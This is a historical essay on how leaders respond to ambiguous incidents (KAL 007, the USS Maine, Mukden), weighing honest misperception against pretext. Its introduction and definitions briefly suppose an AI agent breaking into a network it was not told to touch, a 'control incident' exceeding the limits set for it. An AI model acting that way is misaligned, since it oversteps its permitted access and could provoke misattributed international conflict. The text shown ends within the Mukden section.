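# Misreading or pretext: how leaders respond to ambiguous incidents, and what an AI incident would bring

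## The two explanations and the questions that separate them

An ambiguous incident is a damaging event whose cause or author is still unknown when leaders must respond. For example, a warship blows up at anchor in a foreign harbour, or a radar crew reports torpedoes on a dark night. Governments have often blamed a rival for such events, and historians explain the blame in two main ways. The leaders may have misread what had happened, or they may have already wanted a war or a larger budget and used the incident as a reason they could give in public.

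Whether a leader misread an incident or used it as a pretext matters in practice, because good evidence delivered quickly can correct a leader who is mistaken but does very little to restrain one who is looking for an excuse. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. An AI agent (a program that pursues a task through many steps by itself) can break into a computer network that nobody told it to touch, and the officials who respond first may be unable to tell the intrusion from a foreign attack.

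### One airliner, two accounts

At 3:26 a.m. Tokyo time on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter fired two missiles at Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Kamchatka and Sakhalin on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. Everybody soon knew that the Soviets had shot the plane down, but not whether they had known what they were firing at.

The incident can be explained as a mistake by American leaders, who worked from intercepted radio traffic and at first had little of it. The earliest flash message, reproduced in *Telegram From the National Security Agency* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, reported only that the Soviet activity "may represent hostile action" against a missing airliner. Later that day US intelligence judged that the pilot should have been able to identify his target. He had come within about a mile of it and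 had mentioned its strobe and navigation lights. President Reagan, who already thought the Soviet system contemptuous of human life, drew the obvious conclusion. He said in his televised speech of 5 September, according to the Reagan Library's text, that there was "no way a pilot could mistake this" for anything but a civilian plane. He does not seem to have wanted a quarrel. Secretary of State George Shultz, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, recalled how intent the president was on developing his relationship with the Soviets. The US response was also mild. Time's *Turning on the Heat* described it as largely limited to civil aviation, whereas Jimmy Carter had imposed a grain embargo after the invasion of Afghanistan.

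The same incident can also be read as an excuse. By 2 September US intelligence had concluded that, for most or all of the flight, the Soviets thought they were chasing an American reconnaissance aircraft. The public learned this only in early 1988, from State Department letters that the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* contrasted with the president's statements. On 4 September Reagan told congressional leaders that he had "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian plane. The next day he gave the speech and signed a directive ordering a "major public diplomatic effort" to keep attention on the Soviet action. According to a CIA historical study (1997), he also used the shootdown to win congressional support for more defence money and the new MX missile. In ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, an American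 official who had gone through the intercepts with an intelligence general in South Korea says he concluded that Reagan took his hard line "for political reasons".

Both accounts rest on true facts, and neither contradicts the other's facts. The official in Korea knew the intercepts well but had no way to know what the president was thinking. A president who wants missiles can also sincerely believe that his enemy murders airline passengers. Knowing whether Reagan ever read the estimate of 2 September would help most in deciding between the accounts, but the Los Angeles Times reported that this was not known.

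The CIA study overstates the case in holding that the official American position never moved from the first assessment. Within weeks, as Time's *Second Opinion* reported, a State Department spokesman conceded that "We do not have the evidence" to show conclusively that the Soviets knew. He was reacting to a newspaper story, though, and intelligence officials told the magazine that the story went too far and that nothing proved the pilots had made a positive identification either way.

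The same puzzle arises on the Soviet side. On 9 September Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told a press conference that the airliner had been on an intelligence mission, and he backed this with claims about warning shots and unlit navigation lights that the Soviet pilot admitted in 1991 were false. But in a secret memorandum, the Defence Ministry and the KGB made much the same claim about the flight to the Politburo, calling it a "political provocation carefully organized by the US special services". According to the CIA study, it is more likely that the top leaders believed this, or had become captives of their own story, than that they were acting out a deception. People may lie about details to defend something they believe, so catching them in the lie is not enough to show that the central claim was a pretext.

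### Four ways to be wrong

The two explanations leave out at least one possibility, as some definitions show. An honest misperception is a sincere false belief about an incident that does not arise from wanting it to be true. A motivated misperception is also sincere and false, but the believer holds it because it suits what he wants or fears. A pretext is a stated reason for a policy that its backers wanted on other grounds, and the person giving it does not believe it or does not care whether it is true. In a staged incident, the side that claims to be the victim arranged the event.

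Two thought experiments help to distinguish the first three. If the leader would still have held the belief without the wish, the misperception was honest. If he would still have made the claim without the belief, the claim was a pretext. If the misperception was motivated, he would not have believed the claim without the wish, or made it without the belief. No one can run these experiments on past leaders, but they show what the evidence needs to establish.

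Some further terms describe that evidence. A prior policy is a course of action that an actor demonstrably wanted before the incident, as Reagan wanted the MX. Attribution is the finding of who or what caused an incident. A correction is later evidence that the first attribution was wrong or unsupported. The estimate of 2 September was a correction that arrived within a day. A control incident is a significant act by an AI agent that breaks the limits set for it and that no operator or adversary ordered.

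Whether the event was real and whether the leader was sincere are separate questions, so the cases need a grid that sorts them by both. "Accident" here includes a shot at a misidentified target, and "no event" means the reported attack never took place.

| What happened | Sincere | Sincere but motivated | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Gulf of Tonkin, 2 August 1964 | – | – |
| Accident | KAL 007, told as a mistake | USS *Maine*, 1898 | KAL 007, told as an excuse |
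| No event | Dogger Bank, 1904 | Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | – |
| Staged | Mukden, 1931 (the Japanese public) | – | Mukden, 1931 (the officers who arranged it) |

The *Maine* was an American battleship, Dogger Bank is a North Sea fishing ground, Mukden is a city in Manchuria, and the Gulf of Tonkin lies off Vietnam. Several of these placements are provisional. Historians have argued over which row the *Maine* belongs in and which column the second Tonkin report belongs in. Cases could also fall in the empty cells. For example, a leader who knows who carried out a real attack but blames somebody else belongs at the top right.

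Whether an attack happened and whether the government was honest about it are separate questions. Crews can fire in good faith at an enemy who is not there, and a government can use a real attack as a pretext. But people often assume, without noticing, that the government lied if the attack never happened and was honest if it did.

### Expectation and desire

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of how a competent person can sincerely believe something false about an event he is watching closely. In a 1968 article, Jervis complained that students of international relations had generally ignored misperception, and he treated it at length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). His central claim is that people fit incoming information into the beliefs they already hold. Intelligent people do this too, because a radar trace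 or a scrap of radio talk means little until somebody brings a theory to it. Scientists read their instruments in the same way. The observer goes wrong when he counts evidence that fits his theory as further support and overlooks that it would have fitted a rival theory equally well. He then becomes more confident, although the evidence gave him no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

The Soviet air defence crews illustrate this. By the Soviet account, American aircraft on a naval exercise in the spring of 1983 flew about 32 kilometres into Soviet airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes. Moscow put the region's air defences on alert and transferred, reprimanded or dismissed some senior officers. On the night of the shootdown, an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane was flying in the North Pacific. When another large intruder appeared on radar, the crews labelled it an RC-135. The CIA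 study calls the local commander's decision "a serious but honest mistake".

The book's second argument, which bears directly on blame, is that people tend to see the conduct of others as more centralised and planned than it is, and to exaggerate their own place in other people's plans. (The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of student notes and not an authoritative source, summarises both points adequately.) Washington and Moscow each saw a plan where there had probably been a mistake. Washington treated a regional commander's decision as a product of the Soviet system, and the US ambassador told the United Nations that pilot error was not the issue. Moscow took what American and South Korean officials insist was a navigational error for an operation by the American secret services.

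Jervis doubted in 1976 that wishes do much to distort what leaders see. *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), which he wrote with Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, gave wishes a larger role. The book distinguishes between unmotivated bias, which comes from expectations and the mental shortcuts everybody uses, and motivated bias, which comes from what a person needs to be true. In the classic example, from Lebow's chapter on the 1982 Falklands war, Argentina's generals were in trouble at home and needed the islands, and they persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight over them.

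One way to tell the difference is to ask what a person with the same expectations but nothing at stake would have concluded. If that person would have made the same error, expectation is enough to explain it, but if the error is found mostly among people it suits, desire or fear was probably at work. This test makes the commander on Sakhalin a harder case. According to Time's reconstruction, he and his pilots may have shot in haste because they feared explaining to Moscow how another intruder had got away. If so, it suited them to believe the aircraft was a spy plane. A less charitable explanation rests on a Soviet journalist's 1991 report that a new law had authorised local commanders to destroy any intruder. If the report was right, the crews may not have cared much what the aircraft was.

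Evidence for an honest mistake consists of signs of sincerity, such as a diary entry or secret memorandum that matches the public speech, while evidence for a pretext consists of a prior policy. A leader whose misperception was motivated will leave both kinds. Proof of a prior policy therefore cannot by itself establish a pretext, and proof of sincerity cannot rule out that a leader believed what suited him. Motive adds to two difficulties that Levy (1983) gave particular attention to in *Misperception and the Causes of War*: identifying misperceptions, and then showing that they affected the outcome.

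### Whose mind?

The discussion so far has treated "the leader" as one person, but there are usually several people involved. At about 10:40 p.m. on 7 July 1937, somebody fired two shots at a Japanese company on night exercises near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Peiping, now Beijing. At roll call, one private was missing. Iwatani (2023) traces the events that followed almost hour by hour in *Revisiting the Outbreak of the Sino-Japanese War*. The private had lost his way and soon turned up. But by 12:10 a.m. a brigade adjutant was telling the army's liaison office in Peiping that the Chinese had fired eighteen times, and the search for the soldier was becoming a search for whoever had shot at the company.

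Japanese officers then responded in different ways. The regimental commander ordered a battalion to prepare for battle before it negotiated. A staff officer in Tianjin wanted an apology, with a company of troops on hand in case talks failed. The colonel at the liaison office pressed for a joint mission to calm the situation, and a major went around the Japanese units waving a white flag, though they did not always obey him. The Chinese were also divided. The mayor of Peiping ordered his side to avoid escalation, while a brigade commander told his men to counterattack without fail if the Japanese provoked them.

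There is no single answer to what "Japan" believed that night. The adjutant may have passed on a garbled report in good faith to a superior who found it useful. Even the change in the stated purpose of the search, which would normally count as a sign of pretext, could have come from confusion. James Crowley's *A Reconsideration of the Marco Polo Bridge Incident* (2011), first printed in 1963, notes that many historians have treated the affair as a Japanese military conspiracy like Mukden. They may be right, but they are also doing what Jervis described, and anyone who has just read about one staged incident should expect to be too quick to see others as staged.

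Each person needs a separate place in the grid, because government offices differ in what they notice as well as in what they want. Keren Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention thesis" predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies will pick out different signals of an adversary's intentions and read them differently, with leaders relying on their own theories and expectations. Something like that happened in September 1983, when Air Force intelligence dissented from the public condemnation at the time and the CIA and the National Security Agency doubted it within a day. Members of Congress had the president's assurance of definite proof and no intelligence estimate to compare it with, so a legislator who voted for the MX in the belief that the Soviets had knowingly killed 269 civilians was honestly mistaken, whatever Reagan himself believed. The same is true of a newspaper that printed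 the claim.

### The judge's four questions

One question is what happened and what people could have known at the time. Answering it means dating each statement and comparing it with the evidence available that day, because later knowledge makes old errors look like lies. A first intelligence assessment roughly supported Shultz's accusation on 1 September, but by the time Reagan made his on 5 September, a newer assessment contradicted it.

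One question is who wanted the policy before the incident. The best evidence is a document that predates the incident, such as a budget request or a war plan. If nobody wanted the policy, pretext is very unlikely. If somebody did, pretext and motivated misperception are both still possible, and it matters a good deal who that person was, because a colonel's plan for a war is poor evidence of what his prime minister was thinking.

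One question is what the decision-makers knew when they acted. A government can have a report that its leader never sees, so anyone judging the case must trace which documents reached which people, and compare what people said in public with what they wrote when they did not expect the public to read it.

What did the leaders do with doubts and corrections? An honestly mistaken leader may be slow to change his mind, but he has no reason to avoid contrary evidence or hide it from others. A leader whose misreading is motivated will demand much stronger evidence for an unwelcome report than for a welcome one. A leader using a pretext will bury the correction or replace the old reason with another for the same policy. People also bury evidence to protect a story they believe or to avoid disgrace, so concealment should be weighed with the answers to the other three questions. For example, the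 Soviet memorandum on Flight 007 called the flight an American provocation but admitted that it had not been possible to prove it was a spy mission. It advised the Politburo not to reveal that Soviet divers had recovered the flight recorders, because the tapes tended to support the Americans.

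## What destroyed the USS Maine, and whether it decided the war

The sinking of the American battleship *Maine* is one of the most closely studied ambiguous incidents. Investigators have examined the wreck, or the records of it, five times in a century, and they still disagree about the cause.

Cubans had been in revolt against Spain since 1895. Spanish troops forced country people into areas near military headquarters, and more than 100,000 of them died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*. After a riot in Havana in January 1898, President William McKinley sent the *Maine* there on what he called a friendly visit. The ship had been moored there for three weeks when its forward part blew up at 9:40 p.m. on 15 February, killing 266 of the 354 crew. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, ended his first telegram by advising that "Public opinion should be suspended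 until further report."

### The two inquiries of 1898

Within three days of the explosion, Philip Alger, an explosives expert for the Navy, told the press that he knew of no mine or torpedo outside a ship that had ever set off the magazine, the room where a ship keeps its powder. According to the newspaper report, reprinted in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Analysis of the Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*, he pointed instead to fires in coal bunkers. This was plausible because soft coal can ignite by itself, and one such fire on the cruiser *Cincinnati* had already spread to the fittings of a magazine. Only weeks before the *Maine* exploded, a board of officers had warned that no magazine should be separated from coal by just a single steel wall. One of the *Maine*'s forward magazines had only a single wall between it and the coal. The Secretary of the Navy, John Long, also thought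 at first that the explosion was an accident.

The Navy's court of inquiry, under Captain William Sampson, sat from 21 February to 21 March. It heard survivors and relied on divers working in muddy water. Many witnesses had heard two explosions. The divers found that the keel had broken at frame 18 (frames are a ship's ribs, numbered here from the bow) and that the bottom had bent into an upside-down V. Part of the bottom plating stuck out of the water, about 34 feet above where it would have been if the ship had sunk intact. The court concluded that this damage "could have been produced only by the explosion of a mine" under the hull, which had then set off the magazines. It found no evidence against any person.

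The word "only" was too strong. In *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, the standard study of the inquiries, Rickover (1976) points to one exchange in the transcript. The judge advocate asked Commander George Converse, the one technical expert the court examined, whether the magazines alone could have blown out the sides and left the sinking bow to drag the keel into a V. The court therefore knew of a way to explain the V without a mine. Converse replied that this was "difficult for me to realize", but he was also unsure that a mine would have set off the magazines. The court's case against a coal fire also had a gap. It noted that an officer had inspected the bunker that day, but the inspection took place nearly twelve hours before the explosion. On the cruiser *New York*, a fire in the same brand of coal had broken out three and a half hours after an inspection.

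Spain held its own inquiry and concluded that the explosion was internal. The Spanish Commission relied largely on the fact that witnesses had seen no column of water or wave and had found no dead fish, although the harbour was full of fish. The ship's bottom was buried in mud, but the tears in its sides opened outwards. The commission could not say what inside the ship had caused the disaster, and it complained that the Americans had refused to cooperate. Its report went to Washington with a note dated 28 March, the same day McKinley told Congress that the Spanish had been given the "fullest opportunity" to investigate.

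The eyewitness evidence on both sides has not held up well. Ib Hansen and Robert Price, two engineers who worked with Rickover, pointed out that sound travels faster through water than through air, so a distant listener could hear one explosion twice. They also questioned the Spanish arguments that nobody saw a column of water or found dead fish. The night was too dark to be sure of seeing a column, and underwater explosions often kill no fish because none are close enough. The outward tears show that a magazine exploded, but the American court accepted that too, so the Spanish had not proved their account of the cause, though it was probably right.

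### The wreck exposed

In 1911 Army engineers built a ring of steel cylinders around the wreck and pumped out the water, so a new Navy board under Rear Admiral Charles Vreeland could inspect the hull in the open air. The board was better qualified than Sampson's court, and no war was in prospect. It concluded that the magazine explosion, not a mine, had bent the keel at frame 18. That bend had been the main evidence for a mine in 1898.

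But the mud had also hidden damage about 45 feet further aft, where roughly 100 square feet of bottom plating had folded inward below the magazine that held reserve powder for the 6-inch guns. The board could explain this only by a charge outside the hull, so it again blamed a mine, but in a different place.

Many accounts leave out this change of mind. Scientific American's *Destruction of the "Maine" by a Low Explosive Mine* reported in 1911 that the new report sustained the old one. Fisher (2009), in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, also says the 1911 board attributed the upside-down V to a mine. The two boards should not be counted as supporting the same finding, because they disagreed about where the mine had been and what it had done.

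John Bucknill, a British military engineer and mine expert, had called the 1898 verdict absurd. He argued that a mine big enough to do the damage would have caved the bottom in as a dome, without a sharp angle. The 1911 report did not convince him either. After fourteen years, nobody in Havana had come forward with even a rumour of a mine in the inner harbour.

### One folded plate

Hansen and Price worked mainly from photographs taken in 1911. They placed the centre of the explosion in the 6-inch reserve magazine and estimated that most of its 11,190 pounds of powder had gone off, about a sixth of all the powder stored forward. The blast removed the sides and decks, leaving the bow attached to the rest of the ship by little more than the keel and some bottom plating. The bow, now top-heavy, rolled onto its starboard side and levered its end of the keel upwards, while the flooded after part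 sank and tilted down towards the break. On this account, the V in the keel formed after the explosion, as the ship sank.

The folded plate was harder to explain. They thought a mine could have ignited the magazine only if it burst against the bottom of the ship or very close to it. A Spanish contact mine of the time would then have mangled the outer plating over an area 15 to 25 feet across and probably broken the keel nearby. Instead, the plate had bent smoothly and the keel there was whole. The inner bottom was also more badly damaged than the outer bottom, whereas an outside blast should have damaged the outer bottom more. They suggested that the plate folded inward because the walls of the magazine whipped it upwards as they tore loose, or because the water rushing back pushed it in. Hitting the harbour floor may have bent it further. They admitted that all this was conjecture.

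The engineers concluded that the cause was internal and that a fire in the neighbouring coal bunker was the most likely trigger, though they could not prove it. They used the phrase "without a doubt" for the magazine explosion, which both Navy boards had also accepted, but Fisher quotes it as if it covered their finding of an internal cause.

In 1998 National Geographic commissioned a computer study from the firm Advanced Marine Enterprises. According to Fisher's summary, the study found that a bunker fire could have heated the nearest powder canister, four inches from the wall, enough to ignite it within four hours. A mine made from a wooden keg and 100 pounds of black powder could also have sunk the ship, if luck or skill had put it in exactly the right place. The firm leaned towards a mine because, by its analysis, an explosion that began inside would have blown the folded plate outwards.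 A hollow in the harbour floor under the wreck also suggested a mine. The firm said its findings were not definitive, and some of its own analysts did not accept them.

The engineers disagree because two violent events acted on the same steel plate, and nobody can observe which came first. If a mine exploded first, it folded the plate inwards at once, but the huge magazine explosion directly above should then have flattened it outwards again. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, makes this objection and adds that the plate is scarred on its inner side but not on its outer side. If the magazine exploded first, the plate should have gone outwards, and something had to pull or push it back in during the next few seconds. Each theory needs a second step to explain the plate's final position. The accident theory's step seems easier to believe, since sinking ships do bend steel, but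 Hansen and Price did not test it by experiment.

Most of the recent Navy writing favours an accident. Fahey, a Navy historian, thinks the evidence for one is overwhelming. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, finds a mine highly unlikely in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* (2018), but lists some weaknesses in the coal-fire theory. Both Navy boards had members with first-hand experience of bunker fires, and both ruled one out. One modern analysis also suggests that the *Maine*'s coal behaved more like anthracite, a harder coal that is less likely to ignite by itself. McSherry, in *Why Did the Battleship Maine Sink?*, rejects the coal fire altogether, partly because crewmen in contact with the bunker's walls reported no heat. He suspects that Cuban rebels laid a small mine to bring the United States into their war. No direct evidence supports this, and Hansen and Price thought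 it most unlikely that civilians could have made such a mine and placed it beside a guarded ship.

We can be fairly confident that the explosion began inside the ship, but much less confident that burning coal started it. A small-arms accident or sabotage by a crewman would also be an internal cause, so doubt about the coal doesn't support the mine theory. People often think it does because they treat the two claims as one finding.

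### An explosion, a culprit and a reason for war

The slogan "Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!" implied that something outside the ship had exploded, that Spaniards were behind it, and that this was a reason for war. Sampson's court had claimed only that there was an explosion outside the ship.

The evidence against Spain was always thin. Fitzhugh Lee, the American consul general in Havana, cabled on 28 February that he was almost certain a mine had destroyed the ship and equally certain that the Spanish government was innocent. Spain had also just sent one of its best cruisers, the *Vizcaya*, on a return visit to New York. The cruiser anchored off the port three days after the explosion, and its captain learned of the disaster only then. A government planning to blow up an American battleship would probably not have left such a ship within easy reach.

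Two days after the explosion, Fisher recounts, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* printed a drawing of the *Maine* anchored over a mine, with wires running to a Spanish fort. Other papers were more careful about assigning blame. In Oregon, The Corvallis Gazette ran *Ship Was Blown Up By a Floating Mine* with the line "RESPONSIBILITY IS NOT FIXED" near the top of the front page.

Some officials moved towards the *Journal*'s view. By April Lee was telling senators that Spanish officers had exploded the mine, although he still cleared the governor of Cuba, General Ramón Blanco. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations then reported that the mine had lain in a Spanish harbour, near a buoy that Spanish authorities had chosen for the ship. The committee had learned nothing new about the wreck, and two of its naval witnesses had not seen the court's full report.

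Someone could believe that the explosion justified war without believing that Spain caused it. Sigsbee argued after the war that it hardly mattered who had laid the mine, because Spain was responsible for the safety of ships visiting its ports. But his argument depends on there having been a mine, since Spain's policing of the harbour would be irrelevant if a coal fire on board had set off the ship's powder.

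### From the court's report to the joint resolution

Three weeks before the court finished, McKinley knew roughly what it would find. On 28 February he discussed Lee's cable at the White House with Long, Assistant Secretary of State William Day and the Navy's chief of ordnance. He prepared for war without waiting for the report. On 6 March he and Long put the ordnance bureau on a war footing, and within days both houses of Congress had voted $50 million for defence with no votes against.

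McKinley was still trying to use the finding to get a settlement. On 20 March Day cabled the American minister in Madrid that the court would blame a mine, and that prompt action by Spain could resolve the matter peacefully. McKinley sent the report to Congress on 28 March. In his accompanying message, which opens the U.S. Senate's *Message from the President of the United States*, he repeated that the court had no evidence against any person. He expressed trust in the "sense of justice of the Spanish nation" and asked Congress for "deliberate consideration".

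Meanwhile McKinley was asking more of Spain over Cuba itself. On 26 March he offered American help if Spain would feed the people it had driven from their land, let them go home and grant Cuba full self-government. Day, asked to define full self-government, answered on 28 March that it meant independence. Rickover thinks war was almost inevitable from then on. Spain announced a ceasefire on 10 April, but it left the details to General Blanco and had not accepted the American terms.

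McKinley sent his message the next day and asked for authority to use the army and navy to end the fighting in Cuba. He was careful about the *Maine* and accused nobody. He wrote that the court had the government's "unqualified confidence" but had not assigned responsibility, which "remains to be fixed". He argued that the disaster proved Spain could not guarantee the safety of an American warship on a peaceful visit to Havana. Like Sigsbee's later argument, this requires that a mine sank the ship, but not that a Spaniard was to blame. Still, nothing in the message would have made a congressman who already suspected Spain reconsider. Long, who supported the president, thought the message was weak in logic.

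Congress spent much of the next week arguing about whether to recognise a Cuban government. On 19 April it passed a joint resolution authorising the president to force Spain out of Cuba, and McKinley signed it the following day. In the preamble Congress described abhorrent conditions in Cuba, "culminating, as they have, in the destruction of a United States battle ship". McSherry is therefore wrong to claim that the United States never used the loss of the ship as a reason for war. Congress did not say who was responsible, but by presenting the explosion as the climax of Spanish misrule, it ruled out an accident without giving an argument.

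### How much the ship mattered

The traditional account blames the war mostly on the newspapers. Cox writes that inflammatory coverage produced "hysteria" in the American public, then goes straight on to the votes in Congress, 311 to 6 in the House and 42 to 35 in the Senate. The press did spread the belief that Spain was guilty, which no official inquiry had endorsed, but it is harder to show that this belief influenced the people who decided on war. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge received many letters and telegrams in these weeks, and most urged him to support President McKinley, who was still holding Congress back. Lodge did fear that the Republicans faced disaster at the next election unless McKinley acted. But voters may have been angry about three years of war and starvation in Cuba, which they could have learned about from sober newspapers too.

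Historians who focus on diplomacy give the ship a smaller role. In *An Unwanted War* (1992), John Offner argues that neither government wanted to fight. The Cuban rebels would accept nothing short of independence, no Spanish government could easily survive granting it, and McKinley was under too much political pressure at home to wait. In *The Spanish-American War and President McKinley* (1982), Lewis Gould defends the president against the old charge that he was weak and gave in to public clamor. McKinley's conduct in March gives Gould some support. Naval planners wanted him to treat Spain's sending torpedo boats across the Atlantic as a cause for war, and he refused. He also delayed his message to Congress for several days, partly because he hoped Spain would concede more.

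McKinley arguably helped create the deadlock by making independence his condition two days after offering terms that could have meant something less. But Long, who watched him closely, believed that emotion in Congress was endangering the president's chances of keeping the peace. So the pressure was real, but that does not mean McKinley had no choice about how to respond to it.

The historian Louis Pérez argues in *The War of 1898* (1998) that histories centred on the *Maine* make the war look like a product of chance, and so distract from decades-old American ambitions to control Cuba. Events before the explosion give this view some support. McKinley's administration told Madrid in the summer of 1897 that the fighting must end, and repeated the warning in December. In January the Navy kept on men whose enlistments were about to expire and moved a squadron towards Florida. Rickover sees the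 *Maine*'s visit as another step in this campaign of pressure.

These events show that McKinley already had a policy of making Spain end the war in Cuba, but not that he had decided to fight to achieve this. In the March negotiations, his government told Madrid that he did not want the island. Sending a battleship through the narrow, fortified entrance of Havana harbour would also have been an odd way to begin a war he thought imminent. Other Americans wanted more than he did. While Long took an afternoon off on 25 February, his deputy, Theodore Roosevelt, ordered the American squadron at Hong Kong to be ready to attack the Philippines if war came. But that order followed earlier discussions, and Long was more upset that Roosevelt had moved some guns.

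The explosion seems to have mainly affected when the war began and how large a majority supported it. Fahey thinks it probably made war inevitable, especially once the court had blamed a mine. Rickover, in closing pages reprinted in History Matters' *Better Late Than Never?*, suggests that a verdict of accident or unknown cause might have made the debate more reasonable and perhaps prevented the war, but he considered the chance slim. He is probably right, since a different verdict would have removed one of McKinley's arguments without settling the quarrel over Cuban independence.

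### What a finding of accident cannot show

The engineers' 1976 conclusion does not prove that anyone lied in 1898. Sampson's court could not see the folded plate, and it lacked the Second World War evidence on explosions in steel ships that Hansen and Price drew on. Sigsbee also acted as if he believed the ship had been attacked. When he reached the deck of his sinking ship, his first order was to post sentries against boarders, well before he could have worked out which explanation would be better for his career.

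Some outsiders with less at stake also believed the mine theory. Sir Maurice Low, a respected English journalist, wrote privately to Long from Havana that he had tried hard to convince himself the explosion was an accident and could not. But Bucknill, also British, read the same court's testimony and thought a mine absurd, so an honest person in 1898 could have reached either conclusion.

The Americans who had to decide what destroyed the Maine were under pressure to blame a mine. A coal fire would have reflected badly on Sigsbee, his crew and the design of the Navy's new ships. Fahey notes that Roosevelt attacked talk of an accident as taking "the Spanish side". Rickover doubts that any inquiry would have blamed a mine if the ship had blown up in a friendly port with the same damage. If he is right, the error was a motivated misperception, in which sincere officers too easily accepted the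 answer that suited them.

This diagnosis fits the 1911 board less well, because it had less to fear and still concluded that a mine destroyed the ship. Rickover speculates that the board was unwilling to suggest that the nation had gone to war by mistake. But that summer, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *The Maine*, the chief of the Army engineers had told reporters that an external explosion was impossible. If an officer of his rank could say so publicly, the board probably could have too, and the simpler explanation is that it misread the folded plate.

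The most serious criticism of McKinley and Long is that they did not try very hard to find out what destroyed the Maine. Alger had explained within days why he suspected a bunker fire, but the court never called him. Charles Munroe, a leading authority on explosives, offered his services and received only an acknowledgement. The president and his navy secretary knew what the court was likely to conclude and could have insisted on experts, so Rickover infers that they were satisfied with what they heard. Leaders could behave this way because they sincerely believed there was a mine or because they did not much care whether there was one. New evidence about the hull could not show which was true of McKinley and Long. Even a piece of mine casing from the harbour mud would show only that the court had reached the right answer without good enough reasons.

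## The Mukden incident and the search for a policy wanted beforehand

Historians still argue about what destroyed the *Maine*, but few doubt that Japanese army officers set off the explosion on the railway near Mukden on 18 September 1931. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers and began the conquest of Manchuria the same night. It is harder to judge whether Japanese officials wanted this policy before the incident, because they were divided. Some had wanted to occupy Manchuria for years, while others were still trying to prevent it that evening.

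### The officers' plan

Japan had unusual rights in Manchuria, the north-eastern region of China. It leased the territory around Port Arthur, controlled the South Manchuria Railway, and kept about 10,000 troops, mostly from its Kwantung Army, to guard both. By the late 1920s Chinese nationalists were demanding the railway back. Japan's foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, hoped to settle such disputes by negotiation, but many army officers thought negotiation was futile.

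Much of the evidence about these officers comes from the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), which tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo after the Second World War. According to *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the IMTFE's judgment, Kwantung Army officers had already tried to start a conflict in 1928, when they killed Chang Tso-lin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, by blowing up his train. They then tried to obtain an order sending the whole army into action, but a staff officer who apparently did not understand its purpose blocked it. The prime minister wanted to court-martial the killers, but the army resisted, and his cabinet fell the next year.

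Two staff officers led the second attempt. Colonel Seishiro Itagaki told a friend in May 1930 that Japan had no alternative to force. He wanted to drive out Chang Hsueh-liang, the dead warlord's son and successor, and set up a new state. Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara had been drafting plans for an occupation since 1929. In a memorandum of May 1931, he argued that if the government would not act, the army could create an opportunity through a plot and drag the country along. A civilian ally of the plotters said that he, Itagaki and other officers would bring about an "incident" in Mukden, and by 23 June a court official in Tokyo had heard of such a plot.

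### The night of 18 September

From 14 September the Kwantung Army held noisy night exercises near the barracks of a Chinese brigade just north of Mukden. Chang Hsueh-liang confined the brigade's 10,000 men there to avoid a clash. At about 10 p.m. on the 18th, a small charge exploded on the railway nearby. According to the Japanese account, a lieutenant on patrol with six men ran back about 200 yards, found a piece of one rail missing and came under fire from the fields. The southbound train from Changchun then passed over the gap and reached Mukden on time at 10:30.

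The train's safe passage fits a staged attack better than a genuine one, because the men who controlled the railway would need it to move troops within hours and so had reason to limit the damage. It isn't proof, since clumsy saboteurs also use too little explosive.

The speed of the Japanese response is stronger evidence. At 10:40, ten minutes before the first company of reinforcements reached the site, the commander of the railway guard battalion, Lieutenant Colonel Shimamoto, telephoned Colonel Hirata of the 29th Regiment about the explosion and his plan to attack the Chinese barracks. Hirata immediately decided to attack the walled city of Mukden as well, and both attacks began at 11:30. The Japanese fired out of the darkness into brightly lit barracks, and most of the Chinese soldiers fled. The Japanese lost two men and claimed to have buried 320 Chinese soldiers. Japanese forces went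 into action at almost the same time along about 400 miles of railway.

Morishima, a diplomat at the Japanese consulate in Mukden, tried to stop the fighting before it spread. He had spent part of the evening looking for army officers to help settle a quarrel over a Japanese captain whom Chinese soldiers had killed in June, but he found none. The Chinese had agreed to court-martial the commander responsible, and a settlement seemed close. The army telephoned Morishima at 10:30, and when he reached its office at 10:45, Itagaki told him that the Chinese had blown up the railway line and that orders for military action had already gone out. When Morishima proposed negotiation, a major named Hanaya drew his sword and threatened to kill anyone who interfered.

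### How the plot came out

Several people on the scene doubted the army's story from the start. According to a summary in the State Department's *List of Papers*, the American vice consul at Mukden reported on 20 September that he did not believe the explosion had caused the occupation. He doubted that the Japanese consular officials believed it either.

Nelson Johnson, the American minister in China, went further. According to RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2016), he found no evidence that the operation was the work of "minor and irresponsible officials". He was right that it was deliberate, but at least partly wrong to infer from the coordination of the troops that the decision had come from high up, since two staff officers had been the main planners. Jervis warned against this error of seeing a rival government as more centralised than it is.

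The tribunal had better evidence of a plot after the war. An important part of it was what Kawakami, who commanded a company at the mining town of Fushun, had said before the incident. He asked local police and civilians what they would do if an event in Mukden on 18 September required his troops to leave. He also asked railway officials to arrange a night train. His defenders claimed that he had general orders for an emergency and had only guessed when it might come. The judges understandably rejected this, because he would have had to guess the exact date of a surprise Chinese attack.

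The IMTFE also reported that several participants had admitted the incident was meant to provide an excuse for occupying Manchuria. In its account of the night, the tribunal did not say who laid the charge. Hanaya described the conspiracy in a 1956 article and named Kawamoto, the lieutenant on patrol, as the man who set off the charge. Hanaya was writing twenty-five years after the incident and may have exaggerated his own importance. But he was confessing to something his side had denied for years, and his account fits the tribunal's independent evidence about Fushun.

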